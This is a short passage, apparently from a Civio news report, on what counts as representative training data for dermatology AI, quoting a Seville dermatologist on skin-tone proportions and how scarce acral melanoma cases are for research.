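People can disagree about what makes training data "representative." José Juan Pereyra Rodríguez, a dermatologist at the Virgen del Rocío hospital in Seville, told Civio that if 90% of a hospital's patients have white skin, developers should train mainly on white skin. That would match the local population, but the data would still include few examples of rare conditions. His hospital diagnoses about 150 melanomas a year, of which two or three are acral. His team had to leave acral melanoma out of the research program it built, and he estimates that the hospital would need about 50 years to collect enough cases.
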